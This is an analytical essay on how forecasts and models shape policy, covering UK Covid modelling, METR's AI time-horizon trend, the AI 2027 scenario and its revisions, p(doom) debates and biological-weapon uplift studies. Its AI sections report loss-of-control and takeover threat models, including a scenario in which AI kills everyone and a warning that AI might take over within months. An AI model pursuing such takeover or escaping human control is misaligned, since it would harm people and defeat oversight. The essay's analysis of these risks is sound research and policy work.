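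The modellers were already having doubts. On 10 March the epidemiologist Steven Riley sent his SPI-M-O colleagues a short paper in which he argued that the single-wave plan would overwhelm critical care and push deaths several times higher than the worst case. He also argued that frightened people would stay at home anyway, so the country would suffer the economic damage of a lockdown as well as the deaths. Over the next few days, teams at Imperial, Cambridge and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) broadly confirmed his argument with further modelling.

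Meanwhile, newspapers were asking why Britain was not following Italy, which had locked down on 9 March. Scientists demanded to see the government's models, and ministers had to deny that they were aiming for herd immunity. On 16 March SPI-M-O recommended general social distancing and school closures. SAGE discussed the Imperial paper and changed its advice the same day. At 5 pm Johnson announced new restrictions while Imperial put Report 9 online. He announced school closures on 18 March, the closure of pubs and restaurants on 20 March and a compulsory stay-at-home order on 23 March.

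Johnson did not mention the Imperial work in his speech, and his chief scientific adviser called the change in strategy "semantic". Newspapers nevertheless credited Imperial with the change almost unanimously. The *Daily Mail* wrote that Imperial's projections had forced a U-turn. Newspapers no longer mentioned that the same modellers had supported the earlier plan. Engelmann and colleagues call this last period "domestication", because newspapers adopted the modellers' language and wrote as if modelling had guided policy all along.

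### Did Report 9 cause the decision?

Van Basshuysen and colleagues argue that the Imperial model may have changed the epidemic through its influence on scientific advice, ministers and the public. For its influence on advice, they cite the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who noticed that SAGE at first listed options without recommending a goal. By 9 March it was endorsing a goal but leaving the means open, and on 18 March it told the government to close schools. Between those dates, its members had seen an Imperial graph that plotted projected demand for critical care against the available beds. Birch suggests that some of them may not have grasped the size of the gap before. Van Basshuysen and colleagues think the model clearly influenced ministers, since the government changed strategy immediately and adopted almost all the recommended measures within days.

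Report 9's projection of half a million deaths probably did not change ministers' minds, because officials already had a slightly larger figure in February and had decided to wait. Its comparison with hospital capacity was newer and probably mattered more, but Riley had made that comparison six days before the report came out, and other teams had reached similar results.

Engelmann and colleagues conclude that modelling gained authority because the modellers' revised advice matched what the press already expected. Their evidence is strong on how newspapers wrote about modelling but weaker on why ministers acted, because articles and minutes do not show what ministers would have done if the results had been different. The timing also suggests that the modellers deserve more credit than this conclusion gives them, since Riley wrote before the worst of the press criticism and several groups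 checked his argument before SAGE changed its advice. If those groups had found that hospitals would cope, SAGE would have had little reason to do so that day, although public pressure might soon have forced ministers to act.

Most likely, modelling done between 10 and 16 March informed the advice, and the published report then gave journalists, and later the government, a way to explain the change publicly. In early March, when the government wanted to wait, the modelling available then had been just as useful to it.

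Citation counts can't show whether pandemic models drove policy or supplied reasons for it. In *Policy impact of the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team* (2024), van Elsland, O'Hare and colleagues, including Ferguson, found 1,746 references to the team's work in policy documents from 41 countries and treated them as a sign of policy impact. The references appeared an average of 256 days after the work they cited, too late to have informed most emergency decisions.

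### Can a projection succeed by preventing what it projects?

Far fewer than 510,000 people died in the first wave, and some critics took this as proof that the model was too pessimistic. Van Basshuysen and colleagues reply that the model projected 510,000 deaths only if nobody acted, so government action does not make the projection false. The problem of finding a forecast that remains correct after people react to it, p = f(p), arises only for unconditional forecasts.

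They also argue that a model can succeed by changing the course of an epidemic as well as by describing it. They compare this to a doctor telling a patient that he will probably die of a heart attack within ten years unless he stops smoking and drinking and exercises more. If the patient changes his habits and lives, nobody calls the doctor incompetent. But they say that "there should be no wishful modelling", meaning that people may consider a model's effects when they judge it afterwards, but modellers must not build or choose a model for its effects.

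The limit is needed because a doctor who exaggerates may also get the patient to stop smoking. The absence of a disaster is equally consistent with a sound warning and an inflated one, so the warning needs separate support. One check is to compare what happened with the scenario whose assumed policies were closest to the real ones.

The third route, through the public, makes that check harder. People in many places reduced their contacts before any government ordered them to. Some may have been reacting to published projections and others to news from Italy, and van Basshuysen and colleagues accept that this route is more speculative. Report 9's do-nothing scenario assumed that people would not change their behaviour of their own accord, even as hospitals overflowed. Crediting the lockdown with the whole difference between that scenario and the actual death toll therefore overstates the lockdown's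 effect.

Van Basshuysen and colleagues also mention unwelcome effects. Distrust of the Imperial figures may have made ministers more reluctant to act in autumn 2020, when they rejected SAGE's call for a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown. Modellers who report deaths and hospital beds may also draw attention away from economic and psychological harm.

### The Omicron scenarios

In late November 2021, scientists in South Africa and Botswana identified the Omicron variant. Omicron infections were soon doubling about every two days in Britain. England was under "Plan B", fairly light measures that included masks and working from home, and ministers had to decide whether to go further.

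How dangerous Omicron was to someone with no immunity, its intrinsic severity, was unknown. South African patients seemed to do better than patients with the earlier Delta variant, but many had already had Covid, which could have protected them. The LSHTM team assumed that Omicron was intrinsically as severe as Delta. SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on COVID-19, 15 December 2021* (2021) combined the work of LSHTM and the University of Warwick into these ranges for England:

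| Measures | Peak hospital admissions per day | Peak deaths per day |
|---|---|---|
| Plan B only | 3,000 to 10,000 | 600 to 6,000 |
| Rules like those of Step 2 of the spring 2021 reopening | 3,000 to 7,000 | 500 to 3,000 |
| Stricter rules, like those of Step 1 | 1,500 to 5,000 | 200 to 2,000 |

The warning "These are not forecasts or predictions" appeared above the ranges. The next day's *SAGE 99 Minute* also made its advice conditional. The government would need stricter measures "very soon" if the aim was to keep admissions below 3,000 a day.

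On 18 December, Fraser Nelson, editor of *The Spectator* and a critic of lockdowns, asked SPI-M-O's chair, Graham Medley, on Twitter why the modellers had left out a scenario with a milder Omicron. JP Morgan had rerun the LSHTM scenarios with that assumption and found that Covid patients would fill only a third as many beds at the end of January as at the peak a year earlier. Medley replied, "We generally model what we are asked to model," and added that decision-makers were generally interested only in situations that required a decision. Nelson published the exchange in *My Twitter conversation with the chairman of the Sage Covid modelling committee* and concluded that officials might be commissioning only scenarios that pointed to lockdown.

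Nelson was mostly wrong about severity. According to SPI-M-O's *Statement on COVID-19, 19 December 2021* (2021), the ranges already drew on Warwick scenarios in which Omicron was 20% to 50% as severe as Delta, and Warwick had also tried 10%. Even at 20%, Warwick projected a peak of 3,000 to 9,000 admissions a day. Six SPI-M-O members, including Medley, replied to their critics in *SPI-M modellers* (2021), published in The Spectator. They wrote that some groups had included milder scenarios, that nobody could yet say which was likeliest, and that the teams had given the government the best cases as well as the worst. They added that policymakers preferred uncertain results now to precise ones weeks later.

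The cabinet decided against further restrictions and kept England on Plan B. When the Science and Technology Committee questioned Medley the following March, an MP on the committee said deaths had peaked at about 285 a day (*UK science, research and technology capability and influence in global disease outbreaks*, 2022). That is less than half the lowest figure in the range for Plan B.

Medley gave the committee two main reasons. The first was that the modellers had assumed Delta's generation time, the interval between one infection and the next, when Omicron's was shorter. A shorter interval lets cases double quickly even if each person infects fewer others, in which case fewer people catch the virus overall. The second was that the modellers had not tried to predict voluntary caution, and around 15 December people cut their contacts about as much as in an earlier lockdown. According to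 the same MP, a Danish group that allowed for such caution came closer to the actual outcome. Medley said his colleagues had no data from which to predict behaviour, and that leaving it out was "maybe" an error.

He also defended his remark on Twitter, saying that modellers were free to model whatever they liked but that there was no point in modelling something decision-makers had no interest in. Brooks-Pollock and colleagues describe the usual procedure. Civil servants and the chairs turn a policy "ask" into a question that modellers can answer, and at least two groups then work on it independently.

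This procedure can narrow the results without anyone wanting a particular answer. If officials ask mainly about outcomes that would need a decision, the published scenarios will lean towards bad outcomes. Medley also said that the worst thing for him as chair would be for ministers to ask why he hadn't told them it could be that bad. He described no matching fear of having been too gloomy. The commissioners also left out the costs of restrictions. Freedman points out in *New approach needed to avoid Covid data disputes and modelling misunderstanding* that nobody had modelled these costs at any stage of the pandemic.

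The committee's chair, Greg Clark, complained that ministers had to make decisions even when the modellers gave them scenarios without probabilities, so they would have to rely on an uneducated guess instead of an educated one. Medley answered that if the modellers named a favourite scenario, everyone would look only at that one. Clark's argument seems stronger, because modellers can give rough odds for several scenarios without naming a favourite. Medley accepted that experts could have produced such odds for the biological unknowns if they'd had time.

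The cabinet's decision also shows that alarming scenarios need not determine policy. Medley took it as a sign that ministers understood the figures were not predictions, and noted that they had acted with some caution by speeding up booster vaccinations and putting hospitals on standby. He could not say what had persuaded them. The low death toll does not prove that they judged well. The first estimates of Omicron's severity from Scotland and England reached SPI-M-O (2021) only on 22 December, and Medley told the committee that everything turning out well "does not mean to say it was going to happen".

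### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, found in its *Module 2, 2A, 2B, 2C Report* (2025) that the government should have imposed the first lockdown a week earlier. Her executive summary stated that "modelling has established" that a lockdown on or immediately after 16 March 2020 would have cut first-wave deaths in England up to 1 July by 48%, or about 23,000.

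The figure of 23,000 lives is the difference between the deaths that occurred and the deaths a model suggests would have occurred, and it comes from a 2021 paper by Ferguson's group at Imperial. GB News reported in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* that two Oxford academics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, objected that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled fact. Quinn, Connolly and colleagues (2025), all critics of some part of the pandemic response, object more generally in *What Lessons can Be Learned From the Management of the COVID-19 Pandemic?* that most assessments of Covid policies compare events with what models projected would happen without those policies. If so, a mistake in the model also distorts the assessment of the policy.

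The Office for Statistics Regulation, which polices the use of official figures, took up part of the complaint in February 2026. Humpherson, in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, warned that the summary might mislead readers about the 23,000 figure because it was unclear what the model had compared. The Inquiry's secretary, Connah, replied within weeks in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*. He conceded that "established" was too definitive and pointed out that the main report said "estimated" and "could have". He also wrote that the Imperial paper had not made clear that its estimate allowed for voluntary restrictions in the week before a compulsory lockdown. Readers of the summary therefore could not tell how much of the saving was due to the legal order itself.

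The estimate's best defence is that its direction hardly depends on the model. Infections were growing exponentially in mid-March. If they were doubling every four days, a week's delay multiplied them by about 3.4, and moving the whole epidemic back a week would have cut deaths by about 70%. The Inquiry's 48% corresponds to a doubling time of about seven days, which is plausible if many people were already staying at home after 16 March. Critics who say the delay caused few deaths also rely on an account of what would have happened otherwise, though they usually haven't written it down as a model. It remains uncertain exactly how many deaths an earlier start would have prevented, and a figure that stops at 1 July can't show how many of the people saved would have died in the second wave instead.

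Connah also wrote in his letter that Hallett had relied on "the consensus of the evidence" and had found the model useful for illustrating a broader finding about timing. If that is right, she would have reached the same conclusion without the 23,000 figure, which supported a judgment she had made on other grounds.

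## How do AI risk forecasts come to support opposite policies?

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, publishes a chart of the length of tasks the models can complete. People cite it for very different purposes. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes optimists who see it as a sign that machines will soon do most skilled work, safety advocates who see a sign of catastrophe, and chief executives who have changed strategy because AI might replace whole departments. Nguyen and Fithian write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that the chart also helped prompt calls to slow AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and US Senator Bernie Sanders.

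The chart measures none of these outcomes. To base a policy on it, someone first has to use the trend to predict a date, and then argue for a course of action based on that date.

### From a trend to a date

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, timed skilled professionals on most of them, and ran each AI model about eight times on each task. For each model they then fitted the curve

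p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The remaining term, h, is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long a model can work unattended. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days, or seven months.

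If the horizon keeps doubling every D months, the wait until it reaches a target is D × log₂(target ÷ current horizon). Take a current horizon of 16 hours, the point above which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned in May 2026 that its measurements were unreliable. Let the target be 2,000 hours, about a working year. The target is 125 times the current horizon, which takes about seven doublings. That means 49 months if each doubling takes seven months, and 28 if each takes four. Other choices give other waits:

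| Target and assumptions | Months, if a doubling takes seven | Months, if a doubling takes four |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours, 50% success | 49 | 28 |
| 167 hours (a working month), 50% success | 24 | 14 |
| 2,000 hours, 80% success | 65 | 37 |
| 2,000 hours, each doubling 10% quicker than the last | 37 | 21 |
| 2,000 hours, each doubling 10% slower than the last | 66 | 38 |

A forecaster could defend any of these rows, and the waits run from a little over a year to five and a half years.

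The two columns come from different stretches of the same history. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for models released since 2019 but 143 days for those released in 2024, and they had little confidence in the recent trend because it rested on so few models. More recent models fit the faster rate better, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time at four months. For a given period, the rate is fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But which past period best predicts the future depends on investment, chips and how much AI speeds up its own development, none of which the chart shows.

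The 80% row assumes that a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, in the middle of the range that Kwa and colleagues found. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) estimates that, if horizons double every seven months, models will take about 14 months to go from completing a task half the time to completing it 80% of the time. The right success rate depends on the harm. A hacker who can try again after each failure may need far less than 50%, while a hospital would want much more than 80%. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks.

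The tasks are cleaner than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR timed people who were new to them. On a small set of METR's own software fixes, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained the code. At that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer 16 hours could take someone familiar with the work one to three hours.

Small changes in the task set can also change a model's score substantially. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, which fell to just over 7 when the analysis left out tasks that anyone can read online. Surprisingly, recording the model as perfect on every task under 15 minutes cut its horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve fell more steeply once it no longer had to fit a few failures on easy tasks. Such errors affect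 forecast dates less than one might expect. If the true horizon is half the measured one, the forecast date moves back by one doubling time, or four to seven months.

It matters more if the trend does not extend to other kinds of work. In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and noted that measurement had become harder. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training works best where a computer can check the answer, so progress on METR's original tasks may overstate progress on work that needs judgment.

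METR reports that a steady exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. Nguyen and Fithian accept the exponential growth but doubt that every doubling in task length reflects the same improvement. In their reanalysis of 228 tasks, those that take a person 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than those that take 30 minutes. A model can therefore cross that range, almost four doublings, with little real improvement.

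Nobody has shown how long a horizon AI would need to transform society. Kwa and colleagues chose a month partly because new employees take about that long to become useful. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) applies the same trend to the software business and marks horizons of a day, a week, a month and a year. It describes its dates as extrapolations, not forecasts of when AI will replace products. In the table, choosing a month instead of a year halves the wait, a bigger change than most of the statistical corrections make.

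### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known use of the trend is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, with Eli Lifland and others. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 while the United States and China compete. In one ending the leading developer slows down, and in the other it races on and AI kills everyone. The authors presented 2027 as a plausible year, not as the middle of their forecasts. They also published a supporting timelines model, which was a forecast.

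One version of the model extended METR's time-horizon trend until AI could outdo a company's best programmers. It gave considerable weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes D months, all the doublings together take D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = 10D months. So if the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whatever its starting length. The measured starting point also matters less on this curve than under steady doublings. Starting from 1 hour instead of 16 delays the 2,000-hour mark by 16 months if every doubling takes four months, but by only about seven months on the superexponential curve.

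titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, went through the model's code, which runs to about 300 lines. The author, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, wanted a model to have either a strong theoretical justification or a good fit to existing data before anyone made decisions with it, and argued that this one had neither. titotal did not claim that AI progress would be slow. The complaint was that people were basing life decisions on a toy model.

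Lifland read the critique before publication and had already released a revised model, which titotal thought answered some of the objections but not most of them. Lifland replied that the model was imperfect but the "least bad" one available, and that publishing it let others find its faults. In *The practical value of flawed models*, another reader praised the critique and recalled setting the probability of superexponential growth to about zero because it looked suspicious. Lifland's reply works as a defence of forecasting, since someone who has to guess a date should use the best method there is. A government can also choose policies that do not depend on the date, so it needs to know whether the best method is good enough to rely on.

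The AI Futures Project has repeatedly revised its forecasts in public. Its new model from around the end of 2025 put Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" in late 2029. The term means an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the date to mid-2028. The group had shortened its estimate of the time horizon's doubling time to about four months, and one author had cut the horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one. The second change alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months, without any new measurement of AI.

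By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". Lifland and his co-authors could not say which horizon would amount to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would, and people disagreed strongly about the curve. These objections are close to titotal's. Lifland and his co-authors turned to other indicators, mainly how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

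Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts again in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. They define this roughly as AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

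Their main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, together with METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They worked out that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The most aggressive version of their August model had given that less than a 4% chance by November. They then tried several ways of projecting forward:

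- A straight-line extension of recent gains in research taste, roughly the skill of choosing what to try next, gave July or September 2027.
- An extension of how much of Anthropic's research work AI had automated gave late 2027.
- An extension of the speed-ups that staff themselves reported gave mid-2028.
- Their main model, with only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate kept in, gave a median of February 2027.

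The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them draw on the same company's recent record. The last method also assumes that METR's estimate is right. It filters a model that had given that result a probability of less than 4%, although either the model or the result could be wrong. The forecasters said that they were publishing quickly and might have made errors, and that they did not yet know why their earlier model had failed. In its favour, the update does not depend on the superexponential curve that titotal criticised, and even the slowest method listed gives a date less than two years away. The forecast is much better supported than the one from April 2025, though it relies heavily on one estimate from one company. The group has also published results that counted against it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026)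 had found AI progressing at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, later revised to 75%.

### From a date to a policy

An argument from a forecast to a policy needs two more premises. One is a view of what matters most, such as avoiding human extinction, staying ahead of a rival or getting the benefits of AI quickly. The other is a claim about what the policy would achieve. People who share a forecast can disagree about either premise, and so can support opposite policies.

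Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, used a short timeline to argue that the United States should race China to superintelligence. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he extrapolated trends in computing power and algorithms and called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI could do the work of an AI researcher. He expected such systems to speed up research until they produced superintelligence, which would give whoever controlled it a decisive military advantage. He feared a Chinese victory above all and believed a comfortable American lead would leave time to make the technology safe. He therefore wanted the United States to build huge computing clusters at home, guard its laboratories against spies and eventually bring the work under a government project.

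Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued for export controls in a January 2025 essay. He thought AI better than almost all people at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would require millions of chips. If controls kept those chips from China, he argued, the United States and its allies could take a lasting lead. An early date makes this argument easier to make, because the controls need to hold for only a few years, before China can make enough advanced chips of its own. Anthropic also stands to gain if its Chinese competitors are short of chips.

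Lifland and colleagues forecast much the same date but draw the opposite conclusion. They call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow frontier development, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They argue that companies are not on track to make a superhuman researcher share human aims, and that China could probably steal the method for training one. The same fear of Chinese spying led Aschenbrenner to call for a secure and faster American programme.

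Some readers of *AI 2027* have not adopted its authors' policy. US Vice-President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read the scenario. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI became too dangerous, Vance said he did not know, because China might continue. He could accept all of the scenario's claims about the speed of AI and still doubt that an American pause would help.

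A made-up example shows how the two extra premises can change which policy a forecast supports. Two ministers agree that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027. They also agree that a one-year pause by their own country would cut the chance of losing control of AI from 20% to 10% and raise the chance that a hostile state gets ahead from 10% to 25%. The first minister thinks losing control would be ten times as bad as falling behind. She scores the expected harm at 10 × 0.20 + 0.10 = 2.1 without the pause and 10 × 0.10 + 0.25 = 1.25 with it, so she supports the pause. The second minister thinks the two outcomes are equally bad. He gets 0.30 without the pause and 0.35 with it, so he opposes it. If he came to believe that the rival would pause too, leaving the chance of falling behind at 10%, his figure with the pause would drop to 0.20 and he would support it, though both ministers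 would still expect the AI researcher in 2027.

A forecast's date affects which policies are practical. If powerful AI is a year away, a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate would come too late, and a forecast of 2045 makes an emergency pause look wasteful. But long timelines, like short ones, can support opposite policies, such as leaving the industry alone or using the time to build good institutions.

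Lifland and colleagues had already published proposals for pacing American AI development before August 2026, when their forecast timelines were longer. Their November forecast may have made their case more urgent, but it was not the original reason for it. Similarly, someone who opposed a pause when the expected date was 2029 and still opposes one when it is 2027 is probably relying on a belief about China or the value of fast progress, and should have to defend that belief directly.

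### Does forecasting a race start one?

A forecast of a race could help to cause one, because people in a race respond to what they expect others to do. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet. A government that thinks its rival is racing has reason to hurry, share less and accept weaker safeguards. Its rival sees this and has reason to do the same. A forecast of a race and a forecast of no race could therefore each prove correct if enough people believed it. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese drive for superintelligence and that American talk of a race could provoke one.

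Warnings about AI could plausibly lead people to build it, but the evidence that they have done so is weak. The best evidence comes from people describing their own motives. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that AI could kill everyone, had done more than anyone to accelerate the technology. Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in the field, helped the AI company DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. His account suggests that warnings can attract people who want to build AI as well as people who worry about it, but it is one man's recollection, and it is convenient for OpenAI, whose critics often cite Yudkowsky.

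Nobody seems to have shown that forecasts caused an AI race. To do so, a researcher would need to find decisions that changed after officials or investors saw a forecast, and then rule out profit and older rivalries as the reason. The Star reports that AI companies have fought to outdo each other's time-horizon scores and have spent hundreds of billions of dollars partly in the hope of keeping the chart's line rising. But these companies would compete for customers without any chart, and their spending boom began well before METR published one in March 2025. Vance's answer also doesn't show that *AI 2027* made him worry about China, since American politicians were worrying about Chinese technology years earlier.

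Forecasts may also defeat themselves by prompting precautions. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that after METR's November estimate, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. If governments and companies agreed to pause, the forecasts that helped persuade them would not come true. Lifland and colleagues allow for this by forecasting only what will happen if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown, much as Imperial's projection of 510,000 deaths applied only if nobody acted. The condition is reasonable, but it makes the forecast harder to test because people could dispute whether a slowdown was substantial or deliberate.

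The causal evidence is weak here too. Nguyen and Fithian say in the introduction to a statistics paper that the chart helped prompt calls for a slowdown, but this is an observation about advocacy rather than a finding, and such calls don't by themselves slow AI down. The two effects could also occur together. The same short timeline might lead investors to put in more money and regulators to prepare restrictions, and only the net effect would be visible in the pace of AI.

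### Are extinction probabilities fit for policy?

Some arguments start from p(doom), the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make the fullest case against using such numbers in government.

One argument about whether forecasts can justify policy starts from legitimacy. A state that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept, and a number has no authority without the reasoning behind it. There are three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count similar past events, as a car insurer does, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. The second is to derive the number from a theory. That works fairly well for asteroids, whose impacts follow physical laws, but there is no comparable theory of how technology and governments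 will develop. The third is to rely on a forecaster's own judgment, but these estimates vary enormously. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecaster with a strong record on other questions put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts put it at 12% or more.

In their view, a good record on other questions can't settle who is right. They compare a forecaster who always knows the true probability with one who does the same but never goes below 1%. Under one common scoring rule, telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts if they forecast different events, or roughly a hundred thousand if they forecast the same ones. No real forecaster has even the shorter record on comparable questions.

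They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to study or forecast it. Finally, extinction is so bad that even a 1% risk seems to justify drastic measures, so a guess can end up determining policy. They conclude that governments should choose policies that help across a range of estimates and reject those that look compelling only if the risk is serious and urgent, particularly restrictions on AI development.

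Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that people who decline to give a number are still forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and they favour policies that suit a range of estimates. Hickman asks how large the increase would be and what range they mean. Words such as "negligible" obscure these forecasts because readers interpret them so differently. Hickman had a stake in forecasting because she worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, but her argument doesn't depend on who makes it. A reader who commented on the original essay argued that if the uncertainty is so great, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and policies should also work if the risk turns out to be high.

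Hickman also argues that a forecast is useful when its probability changes. On Metaculus, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example shows that forecasts can beat commentary on an unusual event. It is weaker evidence about extinction forecasts, because the invasion forecasters could watch troop movements and learned the outcome within weeks.

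Narayanan and Kapoor answer the charge of inconsistency by arguing that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit freedom, so their own side need not produce an equally good estimate. Someone who puts the burden on those who create a danger, as governments do with new medicines, will reach the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. Forecasts cannot be used to choose between these principles. The strongest part of their essay is therefore the narrower claim that an official should not present a p(doom) figure as though it were a measurement. That claim would apply equally to an official who cited a very low figure as a reason to do nothing.

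Another reader points out in a comment that a government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, and that it can't learn this from a single p(doom), however good the forecast. The figure already includes a guess about what companies and governments will do, so a low estimate may mean that the forecaster thinks AI is safe or expects strict regulation. One can estimate the risk from asteroids if nobody intervenes, but there is no such baseline for AI, because companies work on controlling their systems anyway as part of making a product that sells.

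In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes asking experts for three numbers that add up to one: how strongly the evidence supports a catastrophe, how strongly it supports there being none, and how much they do not know. An expert with firm evidence might answer 0.25, 0.75 and 0, while one who knew almost nothing might answer 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. If each had to give a single probability based on the ratio of the first two numbers, both would say 25%. The first expert's answer is a reason to compare the cost of a safeguard with a fairly well understood risk, while the second's is a better reason to fund research and to avoid steps that would be hard to reverse if the research found that the risk was high.

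## Where do judgments enter a dangerous-capability evaluation?

Before they test an AI model for dangerous capabilities, evaluators have to decide which harm to worry about, which tasks can stand in for it and how large a change would matter. They could defend several answers to each question. The results therefore depend partly on judgment, though they look firmer than a guess about extinction because they come from an experiment.

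*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual process, in which testers list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, they take some action, such as withholding it. An uplift study adds a statistical test and a comparison group of people who don't have the model. Someone then writes a sentence about the result, which is all that most readers will see.

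### Two studies from January 2024

RAND and OpenAI published the best-known early uplift studies, both on biological weapons. The studies tested models from 2023, so their results are weak evidence about the models of 2026, but they required most of the choices that later testers have faced.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a RAND study in which 15 teams planned a biological attack, some with only the internet and others also with a language model. The viability of the two groups' plans did not differ significantly (p = 0.64). If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, notes that each team had only three people and warns against treating this study as conclusive.

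OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. Participants did five written research tasks covering the stages of making and releasing a biological weapon. Graders who did not know who had used GPT-4 marked the answers out of 10 for accuracy. Average scores were higher with GPT-4, by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI reported "at most a mild uplift".

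### The harm and the tasks

A scenario of harm has to specify an attacker, because how much a model helps depends on what the attacker already has. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's resources to the rungs of a ladder. A state laboratory may lack one rung that a model can supply, while a novice lacks so many that the same help is useless. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training may gain more than novices because they ask more precise questions. In OpenAI's study, the biologists' accuracy improved over three times as much as the students', but the biologists, unlike the students, had a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous requests.

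Testers who imagine a trained attacker may find more danger than those who imagine a beginner. Either choice is defensible, since beginners are far more numerous and trained people are closer to being able to do harm. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study at Amazon, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) chose a level in between. Most of their 527 participants had taken a relevant college course but had no degree in the subject. In three of the four scenarios, participants played a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. That minimum focuses the evaluation on catastrophes but leaves out smaller attacks that a model might make easier.

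The choice of tasks seems to matter even more. Testers use written work or harmless laboratory exercises in place of a real attack. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) used eight sets of biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, they also beat experts who had no AI.

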